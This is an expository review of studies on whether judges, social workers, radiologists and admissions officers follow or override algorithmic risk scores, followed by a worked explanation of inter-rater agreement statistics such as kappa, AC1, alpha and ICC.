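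Much of that difference may come from the tool's threshold. It recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while judges deciding without it imposed cash bail in a quarter. Only about 5% of cases led to a new violent crime, so by that standard a rule that flags a third of defendants will count as wrong about most of them, however well it ranks them. A tool could therefore rank defendants better than judges do and still give worse recommendations. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the threshold by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate.

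Many decisions to jail defendants against a tool's advice also appear to prevent little crime. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges who usually followed a tool with judges who seldom did. The first group released more than three times as many defendants, but the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. This comparison avoids the problem of missing outcomes because it counts everyone assigned to a judge, including those in jail, but it assumes that the two groups of judges received similar defendants.

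### When the score itself was wrong

The glitch at the Allegheny hotline made possible an unusual test of whether people override a model when they should. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores workers saw.

Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. The errors mattered most when they affected how a county rule was applied. If the part of the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18 out of 20, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the referral without an investigation.

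| What the worker saw | What the correct score was | Share investigated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory flag | all cases with the flag | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | too low for the flag | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | higher than shown | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | the same or lower | about 30% |

Workers overrode 43% of false mandatory flags, compared with 34% of all mandatory flags, but they still investigated more than half of the families with a false flag. They did better with scores that were too low, investigating those cases about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores. When a referral should have carried the flag but showed a removal score more than 12 points too low, workers investigated it about as often as referrals that did show the flag.

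The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so they could still get the facts despite the glitch. They had also learned the job before the model was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who had always worked with a score would do as well.

Workers may not have noticed the errors. A worker who decided mainly from the call would produce the same results without doubting the score. But workers did give the scores some weight, since their decisions followed the model more closely after the county introduced it.

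The "correct" score is also only the model's prediction from the right inputs, and that prediction can be wrong. Later outcomes give some evidence that the workers were right. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, and to 15% of the others. But that outcome exists only for families the workers chose to investigate, so selective labels limit this comparison too.

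### Two imaging studies with opposite results

Medical imaging researchers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing old scans with known answers. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 17 radiologists in Singapore to read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read every mammogram alone, then again after a month's break with an AI system that displayed risk scores and heatmaps. The disagreement counts fit the second set of readings, so they seem to be cases where a radiologist had access to the AI's result and still decided otherwise.

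| Readers | Disagreements with the AI | AI right | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 consultants | 319 | 174 | 55% |
| 4 senior trainees | 380 | 238 | 63% |
| 9 junior trainees | 838 | 560 | 67% |

In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) seem to have found that radiologists were usually right when most of them disagreed with the AI. Seven radiologists and an AI tool looked for fractures in 336 X-ray images of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones fragile. At least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 cases, and they were right in 76 (88%). In 52 of those, the AI had missed a fracture, and in the other 24 it had marked one that wasn't there.

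Part of the contrast comes from how good each AI was compared with its readers. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one side is right in each disagreement, so

share in which the model is right = ½ + (model's accuracy − reviewer's accuracy) ÷ (2 × disagreement rate).

In Singapore, the AI's accuracy works out at 85.2%. The junior trainees' accuracy was 78.9%, and they disagreed with the AI on 18.6% of readings, which implies that the AI was right in 67% of those disagreements. The consultants were almost as accurate as the AI, so each was right in about half of their disagreements.

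The fracture tool found 61% of the fractures, while the average radiologist working alone found 80%. The radiologists had a special interest in children's imaging, and five of the seven were consultants. The tool's makers had not trained it specifically on fragile bones, which can look unusual after repeated breaks. In an earlier study of children aged 6 to 13, its sensitivity (the share of positive cases it detected) was 94%. In the children with fragile bones, it was 86% even by the most generous measure, which counted any X-ray examination where the tool marked at least one fracture.

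Pauling and colleagues also counted only disagreements with a large majority, while Goh and colleagues counted every reading by every radiologist. A large majority is much more reliable than one person. If seven readers each had a 76% chance of being right and made their mistakes independently, at least five would be right 78% of the time, and at least five would be wrong only about 1% of the time. Real readers tend to find the same images hard, so the advantage is smaller in practice. Still, when all seven radiologists contradicted the AI, they were right in all 26 instances. The 88% is therefore weak evidence of how often a single radiologist should overrule the tool.

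The radiologists in the fracture study made these decisions before seeing the AI's output. The radiologists in Singapore had already seen it and could have changed their minds, so their remaining disagreements with the AI may be a different sort of case. The reference standards differ too. Goh and colleagues confirmed cancers by biopsy and checked that the other women had no cancer diagnosis for two years. Pauling and colleagues relied on two consultant radiologists, who had earlier scans and clinical information that the seven readers lacked. If the consultants and readers misread some images in the same way, their shared error would count as a correct answer.

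How often each side is right also depends on the mix of cases. Half of the women in the Singapore study had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. When the AI reported cancer and a consultant didn't, the AI was right in 157 of 236 disagreements. When only the consultant reported cancer, the consultant was right in 66 of 83. In ordinary screening, a larger share of these reports would be false alarms, whether they came from the AI or the consultant.

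Suppose that 1% of 10,000 women have cancer and that the AI and the consultants make mistakes at the same rates as in the study. The AI and a consultant would then disagree about roughly 970 women, and the AI would be right in only 19% of these disagreements, compared with 55% in the study. Most of the disagreements would be the AI's false alarms. But the AI would find about 16 cancers that the consultant missed, while the consultant would find about 7 that the AI missed.

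## Does showing a score move decisions towards the model?

Decisions can match a model's scores even if nobody reads the scores. At one selective US university, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, and they admitted a larger share of applicants at higher scores. But the models had been trained on the office's past decisions, so scores and decisions would have matched to some extent anyway. To find out whether a score changes decisions, researchers have to compare similar cases where reviewers saw different scores, or where some saw none.

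### Two scores for the same applicant

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Hansol Lee and colleagues report a field experiment at the university. The university had stopped requiring test scores during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the admissions office wanted a signal to help officers direct their attention. The models estimated each applicant's chance of admission from grades, courses, essays, activities and personal details. Officers saw the estimate as a decile, with 10 for the tenth of applicants with the best chances. The scores did not automatically admit or reject anyone, and officers also read recommendation letters, which the models did not have.

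The most direct experiment would deliberately give some applicants an unflattering score, which would be unfair to them. Lee and colleagues instead relied on predictive multiplicity, which means that models with similar overall accuracy can give different predictions for the same person. They built two models with the same method and features. Model 1 was trained on the 2020–21 admissions cycle, and Model 2 on that cycle and the one before. In one test on applicants outside the training data, their AUCs were 0.87 and 0.88. Yet among 19,545 applications in the next cycle, the two models disagreed on the applicant's decile in 73.2% of cases, by an average of about two deciles. For each application, officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

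The experiment measures what Lee and colleagues call algorithmic sensitivity. This is the average change in the chance of a favourable decision when reviewers see the more favourable of two scores for the same person:

algorithmic sensitivity = E[*Y*(higher score) − *Y*(lower score)],

where *Y* is 1 if the applicant gets in and 0 otherwise. Nobody can observe both values of *Y* for one applicant, but the random draw makes the applicants in the two groups comparable. The measure needs no reference standard, which suits admissions, where no later outcome shows who should have got in.

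The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants.

| Model that gave the higher score | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% |
| Model 2 | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% |

Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an average of 0.42 percentage points across both rows, with a standard error of 0.33. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so the true effect could be zero.

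The university admitted only 5.44% of applicants, so an effect of 1.1 percentage points is a fifth of the overall admission rate. It is more than a quarter of the 4.0% admission rate among the applicants in the table when officers saw the lower score. The study could therefore have missed an effect that mattered a good deal to applicants.

A second difficulty is that the models disagreed most about applicants in the middle deciles, who seldom get in whatever score the officers see. Lee and colleagues therefore looked separately at 3,561 applicants to whom at least one model gave a 9 or 10. About 9% of them got in, and seeing the higher score changed that rate by only about half a percentage point on average. This estimate is less precise than the main one because it is based on fewer applicants.

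In the paper's admission rates, a wider gap between the two scores did not have a larger effect, although it should have if officers gave the score much weight. Seeing the higher score raised admissions by about 2.4 points when the models were three deciles apart, and lowered them by about 4.3 points when they were five apart. The paper's own breakdown reverses the sign of the effect for applicants whom Model 1 scored higher. Chance probably explains much of this, because the drop at five deciles comes from just 12 admissions and there is no obvious reason why a higher score would help at one gap and hurt at the other.

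The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have taken it seriously but treated a 5 and a 7 as much the same, which would be sensible given how often two good models differ by that much. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also had no group of applicants without a score, so it cannot show how introducing scores affected admissions.

### Adding a recommendation

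The admissions officers saw a prediction without advice. In Kentucky, bail judges already had a prediction when the state added advice, so Albright (2025) could study the advice separately in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

Kentucky's prediction came from a twelve-question checklist, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and the lack of a verified local address added two. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within a day of booking, a court officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but not the number of points, and the judge decided within minutes.

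From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the checklist unchanged. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

The law recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who made up about 90% of cases, without requiring money. Before the law, judges had released defendants this way in only 32% of all cases. Albright analysed about 131,000 cases, using high-risk defendants as the comparison group, and found that the law raised the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. Judges still required money in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it, so a recommendation can have a large effect and still be overridden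 often.

Some of this effect may not be due to the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off for high risk, whose scores were almost the same. Those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get release without money before the law and 12.7 points more likely afterwards, an increase of 6.2 points. Albright also estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation alone. Since 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got release without money, this is an increase of 30% to 40%.

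The recommendation also affected cases in which judges very likely already knew the risk level. Among defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had a score of zero, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Judges have a reason to be strict, because only mistaken releases come to light. Once the legislature had recommended release, it shared the blame for a bad outcome, so leniency became less risky for the judge. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may also have felt a duty to do what the legislature wanted, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for refusing.

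In Kentucky, the risk level itself also seems to have affected decisions. After the law, low-risk and moderate-risk defendants had the same recommendation, so a jump in leniency at the cut-off between them should come from the label. Defendants just on the "low" side were 9.9 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just on the "moderate" side. This difference is larger than the estimated effect of the recommendation at the other cut-off. The admissions experiment therefore doesn't show that people in general respond to recommendations and ignore scores.

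Albright also describes Hausman's (2024) study of US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release. The predictions changed at the same time, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the recommendations.

Bail decisions may change more than jail populations do. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms based on risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. One possible reason is that some defendants whom judges released without requiring money bail could have paid it.

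### The same tool in two court systems

The Public Safety Assessment is the tool from the Dane County study described earlier, in which judges saw its output in a random half of cases. It gives a defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new crime, and it flags a high risk of violence. Local rules turn these into a recommendation. The officials who decided, called commissioners, held a hearing and had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family and past.

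Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first year of data. Defendants were released on a signature, with no payment, in 705 of 943 cases without the assessment and 705 of 948 with it. The researchers concluded that the assessment had little overall effect.

An average like this can hide movement towards the model, because stricter decisions for high-risk defendants can cancel out more lenient ones for low-risk defendants. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) later reported results for the full trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. For example, among defendants who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, release on a signature fell from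 58% to 45% when the commissioner saw the assessment.

These shifts didn't improve outcomes. Police arrested 28% of defendants for a new crime when the commissioner had the assessment and 27% when the commissioner did not. The two groups also missed court and spent time in jail at similar rates. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the tool was poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County. They also estimate that the choice of bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, in which case even a perfect score could have achieved little.

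A second trial of the tool, in four Utah counties, produced a clearer change. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests. The judges made this decision without a hearing, based on the charges, an officer's account of a paragraph or two and whatever criminal history they chose to look up. In about half of the cases they also saw the assessment. The judges were much stricter than the tool. When it recommended release without cash bail, they granted it in about 20% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and 28% if they had. Across all cases, agreement between the judges and the tool rose from about 42% to 48%.

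Showing the assessment raised agreement by 6 percentage points. Judges would have agreed with it 42% of the time without seeing it, and an agreement rate measured only among judges who saw the tool would combine that existing agreement with the effect of showing the assessment.

### Better decisions without more agreement

A trial in a Colorado county suggests that showing a score can improve decisions even if they match the score no more closely than before. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied 4,681 children whom callers had reported to child protection services between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the new reports and chose to investigate about 30% of the families.

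The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. It relied mainly on the family's history with child protection and used no information about the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly everything it used. They knew what the score predicted but got no explanation of why a particular child scored high or low.

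A random draw decided whether teams could see scores for a household, and the household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Teams could choose whether to use the tool, and according to their notes, they looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (0.13 per child instead of 0.17). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations, a difference that chance alone would match or exceed just under 5% of the time. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not the way of combining them. The evidence of a benefit is encouraging but not overwhelming.

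The teams got this result without investigating more families or following the score. Without the tool, they investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, and that hardly changed when they had it. One reason may be that the law requires an investigation for some allegations and rules it out for others, whatever the family's history. Another possible reason is that 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another one might have added little.

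The teams seem instead to have chosen different children at each level of risk. Suppose callers report four children, two scoring 18 and two scoring 4, and one child at each score is in new danger. The team has time for two investigations. If it investigates one child at each score, it agrees with the model equally often whichever children it picks, but it protects both children in danger only if it picks those two.

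Grimon and Mills tested this by looking at the children teams chose not to investigate. Random assignment made the groups with and without scores similar at the start, and an investigation could not have affected these children because none took place. If they fared better in the group with scores, the teams must have been better at identifying children who didn't need a visit. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower with scores, although this result is also of borderline significance. Among the children teams did investigate, investigators found injuries in about 6% without the tool and 11% with it.

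It is less clear how a single number could help in this way. Grimon and Mills suggest that it saved workers from piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the new allegation. When the score was available, the teams' notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody. The increase was similar for words that place events in time, such as "new" and "prior". The reduction in harm was also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

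A fault sometimes hid the score from teams who tried to look it up. The children in those cases fared about the same as children in the group without scores, which suggests that the score itself mattered and that the tool did more than remind teams to think about history.

Decisions did move towards the model for Black children with below-average risk scores. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate these children than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the two rates were close. But the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

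### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The law did not allow the agency to let the algorithm decide, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided. They took the children in the group where scores were not shown and assumed the agency would investigate the 30% with the highest risk scores. This gives four kinds of case.

| Team's actual decision | Algorithm's decision | How they estimated the child's outcome |
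| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigate | Investigate | Used the actual outcome |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | Used the actual outcome |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | Assumed the child would have been no worse off |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | Assumed a benefit and tried many sizes for it |

The third assumption favours the algorithm, because it means that cancelling an investigation never hurts a child. Even so, the teams with scores did slightly better than the algorithm-only rule, unless an investigation reduced harm by more than one standard deviation. That would be a very large benefit, since the gap in harm between children the agency placed in foster care and other children was less than half a standard deviation. The comparison gives no reason to let the algorithm decide alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that the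 teams were better.

Grimon and Mills also asked whether teams should have been required to investigate the highest-scoring children. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when teams couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above it when they could. A requirement might therefore have helped teams that couldn't see the score, but teams that could see it had already found many of the children they would have found under such a rule.

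### What makes the response stronger or weaker

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that decision aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. The size of the effect varies, and several differences between the workplaces could explain why. Only the Kentucky study changed the advice while holding the risk calculation fixed, so explanations other than the advice are more tentative.

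A recommendation includes an action as well as a prediction. An admissions officer who saw a 7 still had to decide what it meant for that applicant, while a Kentucky judge who heard "moderate risk" knew that the state recommended release without money bail. A recommendation also creates a default, which the judge must give a reason to reject, though in Kentucky a few words were enough. Anwar and colleagues note that most places with such tools cannot require judges to follow them, and that judges often don't. Stronger rules don't guarantee compliance either. Allegheny hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to override mandatory flags, but they still overrode a third of them.

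Accountability can make judges more or less likely to release a defendant. A recommendation to release protects the judge from some of the blame if the decision turns out badly, but a warning exposes the judge to more. In Albright's example, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Admissions officers face little of this pressure, because few people would learn that they had rejected an applicant with a high score.

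How much other information people have probably matters too. The admissions officers had a whole application to read, and the Colorado teams had a new allegation that the model's score didn't take into account. The Kentucky judges had only a short phone call and the Utah judges a thin file, and both moved towards the tool's recommendations. But those judges also had much further to move, because they had been far stricter than the recommendations. Dane County's commissioners already released three-quarters of defendants on a signature, so a tool that mostly recommended the same thing couldn't change many of their decisions.

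The Colorado teams may have used the score well because they discussed it. A supervisor usually looked it up after someone had read the full allegation aloud, and the team had to reach a unanimous decision. But no social workers in the trial decided alone, so the trial can't show whether discussion helped. The tool's benefits looked somewhat greater in larger teams, but the difference could be due to chance, and the agency did not assign team sizes at random.

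Judges who decide alone can respond very differently to the same advice. The American Constitution Society brief found "tremendous variation" in how closely judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed the tools. If only some judges start to follow a tool, average agreement with it can rise while agreement among the judges falls.

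## How is agreement among several reviewers measured?

The simplest measure is percent agreement: take every pair of reviewers who decided the same case, and count the share of pairs whose decisions match. Three reviewers make three pairs. If all three reject a payment, all three pairs match, and if one of them approves it, only one pair does. In general, if *r* reviewers see a case and *r*ₖ of them choose category *k*, the share of matching pairs for that case is

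Σ *r*ₖ(*r*ₖ − 1) ÷ *r*(*r* − 1),

and percent agreement is the average of this share over all cases.

Percent agreement is high whenever one answer is common, even if the reviewers know nothing about the cases. Suppose two analysts each approve a random 80% of payments without reading them. Both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the payments and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. A teaching page, the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, gives the same figure for raters who call 80% of cases "appropriate". If the analysts each approve a random 95%, they agree on 90.5%. A manager told that two analysts agree on 90% of payments therefore can't tell whether they read them without also knowing how often they approve.

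### Correcting for chance

Chance-corrected coefficients compare the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ. The most by which reviewers can beat chance is 1 − *P*ₑ, and the amount by which they do beat it is *P*ₒ − *P*ₑ. Dividing one by the other gives

coefficient = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ).

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. If the two analysts start reading the payments, still approve 80% each, and now agree on 80%, the coefficient is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Landis and Koch (1977) observe in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* that most proposed measures have this form. These measures differ mainly in how they define *P*ₑ.

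Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is for two reviewers. It takes each reviewer's own rate of using each category and asks how often they would agree if they decided independently. If reviewer A puts a share *a*ₖ of cases in category *k* and reviewer B puts *b*ₖ there, then

*P*ₑ = Σ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ.

*Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) includes an example in which two raters sort 200 invented cases into three categories. They agree on 70% of the cases and would agree on 47.5% by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.475) ÷ (1 − 0.475), or 0.429.

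Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, is for several reviewers. It pools everyone's decisions into one overall share *p*ₖ for each category, and

*P*ₑ = Σ *p*ₖ².

With two reviewers, Fleiss' kappa is the same as an older coefficient, Scott's pi. Because it ignores who made which decision, the reviewers can change from case to case, as long as each case has the same number of them. In Fleiss's own data, which R Documentation's *diagnoses* reproduces, different sets of six raters diagnosed 30 patients.

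Pooling also makes the result depend on which raters are included. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) calculates Fleiss' kappa for four raters: one human screener and three passes of the same model. Three of the six pairs therefore compare the model with itself. A model that is consistent across passes could produce a fairly high kappa even if it often disagreed with the human.

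### Ten payments, three reviewers

In this invented example, three reviewers each approve or reject the same ten payments.

| Payment | A | B | C | Matching pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | approve | approve | approve | 3 |
| 2 | approve | approve | approve | 3 |
| 3 | approve | approve | approve | 3 |
| 4 | approve | approve | approve | 3 |
| 5 | reject | reject | reject | 3 |
| 6 | reject | reject | reject | 3 |
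| 7 | reject | reject | reject | 3 |
| 8 | approve | reject | reject | 1 |
| 9 | approve | reject | reject | 1 |
| 10 | reject | approve | reject | 1 |

Of the 30 pairs, 24 match, so percent agreement is 80%. Half of the 30 decisions are approvals and half are rejections, so chance agreement for Fleiss' kappa is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.60.

Gwet's AC1 rests on a different idea of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that reviewers guess in some cases and know the answer in the rest. With two categories, a guess is a coin toss, so a pair that includes a guess agrees half the time. Nobody can see which decisions are guesses, so Gwet estimates how common they are from how evenly the reviewers use the two categories. The estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share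 of rejections. It equals 1 when reviewers reject half of the cases and is close to 0 when they reject almost none or almost all. Halving it gives

*P*ₑ = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

or, with *q* categories, Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) ÷ (*q* − 1). In the example *P*ₑ is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so AC1 is also 0.60. The two coefficients always match when there are two categories and reviewers use them equally.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers at a time. It is 0.40 for A and B, 0.62 for A and C, and 0.80 for B and C. The average is 0.61, close to Fleiss' kappa, but the separate figures show that A agrees less with B and C than they do with each other. They don't show whether A is more lenient than the others or just less consistent.

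### When two reviewers have different habits

A and C agree on eight payments out of ten. With pooled rates their coefficient would be 0.60, but Cohen's kappa is 0.62, because A approves six payments and C approves four. The effect grows with the difference in approval rates. Suppose two analysts agree on 60 payments out of 100. If each of them approves 70, chance agreement is 58% and Cohen's kappa is 0.05. If one approves 70 and the other approves 30, chance agreement is 42% and kappa is 0.31. The pair whose approval rates differ gets the higher kappa, even though both pairs agree equally often. Xie (2013) recounts that Feinstein and Cicchetti made this oddity well known in 1990.

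Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) argue in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that a coefficient is disqualified if it rises when one reviewer is systematically stricter than another. They regard such a difference as evidence that the decisions are unreliable.

Cohen's version has some merit, because the analysts in the second pair agree as often as their approval rates allow. They agree on 60 payments, which is possible only if the lenient analyst's 70 approvals include all 30 of the strict analyst's. The two could rank the payments identically and differ only in where they set the cutoff for approval. But a customer whose payment falls between the two cutoffs still gets a different answer from each analyst. Pooled rates are therefore better for measuring whether a decision depends on who reviews the case, and they give this pair a value of 0.20.

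### Ordered categories

Fraud analysts can also escalate a payment. If one analyst approves a payment and another escalates it, the disagreement seems milder than if the other had rejected it, but ordinary kappa counts both as complete disagreements. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, dealt with this by giving partial credit. Each combination of categories has a weight *w* from 0 to 1, with 1 for an exact match, and

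weighted kappa = (Σ *w* × observed share − Σ *w* × expected share) ÷ (1 − Σ *w* × expected share).

In the 200-case example, Fleiss and colleagues give no credit for disagreements between categories 1 and 2, four-ninths credit for those between 1 and 3, and two-thirds credit for those between 2 and 3. This raises observed agreement from 70% to 78.7%, expected agreement from 47.5% to 56.7%, and kappa from 0.429 to 0.508. Partial credit doesn't always raise kappa, because it raises expected agreement as well as observed agreement.

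Those weights don't follow the numerical order of the categories, since confusing 1 and 2 earns less credit than confusing 1 and 3. Cohen's method allows this because the weights can reflect any differences in how serious the disagreements are. For ordered categories, researchers often use quadratic weights, which *PrivDev* (2026) writes as

*w* = 1 − (distance between the two categories ÷ length of the scale)².

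On a scale of approve, escalate and reject, quadratic weights give a pair of analysts a credit of 1 − (1/2)² = 0.75 when one approves and the other escalates. Linear weights give them 0.5. Whether either figure is right depends on how the consequences of an escalation compare with those of a wrong approval, so choosing the weights requires a judgement about the work. Gwet's AC2 is the weighted version of AC1.

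### Missing ratings

In most workplaces, different cases get different numbers of reviewers. Krippendorff's alpha copes with this by counting disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same case and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. For unordered categories, two ratings disagree by 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numerical ratings, the disagreement is the squared difference. A case with only one rating drops out, since it has no pair.

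*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which four observers rate 12 items, with 7 of the 48 possible ratings missing. For the same ratings, alpha is 0.743 if the five categories are treated as unordered, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers. It rises because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring categories, which count for less on an ordered scale. Two published alphas are therefore comparable only if both were calculated for the same type of scale.

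With unordered categories and no missing ratings, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. For the ten payments, alpha is 1 − (29 × 3) ÷ (15 × 15), or 0.61, while kappa is 0.60. The difference comes from alpha's correction for small samples and disappears as the number of ratings grows.

### Numerical ratings

If reviewers give numbers, such as an estimated probability of fraud, it is tempting to report the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between them. But suppose one analyst rates four payments 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another rates them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is a perfect 1, although they never give the same rating. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, takes account of the gap. It splits the variation in the ratings into three parts:

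ICC = variation between cases ÷ (variation between cases + variation between reviewers + leftover variation).

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the formula for estimating it from *n* cases and *k* reviewers:

ICC(A,1) = (*M*_cases − *M*_left) ÷ [*M*_cases + (*k* − 1)*M*_left + (*k* ÷ *n*)(*M*_reviewers − *M*_left)],

where each *M* is a mean square, the standard measure of spread in an analysis of variance. For the two analysts, the mean squares are 13.33 for cases, 8 for reviewers and 0 for what is left, so the ICC is 13.33 ÷ (13.33 + 0.5 × 8) = 0.77. The "A" stands for absolute agreement. A consistency ICC leaves out the variation between reviewers and would be 1 here.

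ICC(A,*k*) measures the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers, which is higher than that of a single reviewer because individual quirks partly cancel out. If the ICC for one reviewer is 0.30, the average of twelve has an ICC of 0.84. The higher figure applies only if twelve people will rate every case. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six LLMs rate the same 150 items. Both panels were highly reliable on every scale they tried, but agreement between the average human rating and the average LLM rating was consistently lower.

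### The prevalence paradox

The three reviewers then check two more batches of ten payments, with fewer that look like fraud. In every batch, they all agree on seven payments and split two to one on the other three, so percent agreement stays at 80%.

| | Half rejected | A fifth rejected | A tenth rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payments all three approve | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Payments all three reject | 3 | 1 | 0 |
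| Split payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rejections out of 30 decisions | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Expected by chance (Fleiss) | 50% | 68% | 82% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.60 | 0.38 | −0.11 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

When one category comes to dominate the ratings, kappa can fall below zero even though percent agreement stays the same. This is the better known of the two paradoxes that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. Gwet's AC1 rises in this situation because its estimate of the amount of guessing falls.

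This also happens in real data. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models on one attribute, but Cohen's kappa was 0.00. One rater must have given all 14 the same score, which makes kappa zero however often the other agrees. On another attribute they agreed on all 14, and the paper again reports 0.00, although the formula gives 0 ÷ 0 when both raters use a single category. Weighting doesn't fix the problem. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rating the form of legal summaries gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart, but their weighted kappa was −0.11.

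### Is this a flaw in kappa?

Gwet's argument about kappa starts with reviewers whose skill stays the same while the share of fraud changes. Suppose two reviewers each judge 90% of frauds and 90% of honest payments correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They agree 82% of the time whatever the share of fraud. But by Gwet's formulas, their kappa is 0.64 if half of the payments are fraudulent, 0.39 if a tenth are, and 0.07 if one in a hundred is. Their AC1 is 0.64, 0.74 and 0.78 in the same three cases. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots similar curves and finds that the fall in kappa becomes evident once the common category makes up more than 60% of cases. A manager comparing two equally good teams by kappa would rank the one with less fraud lower.

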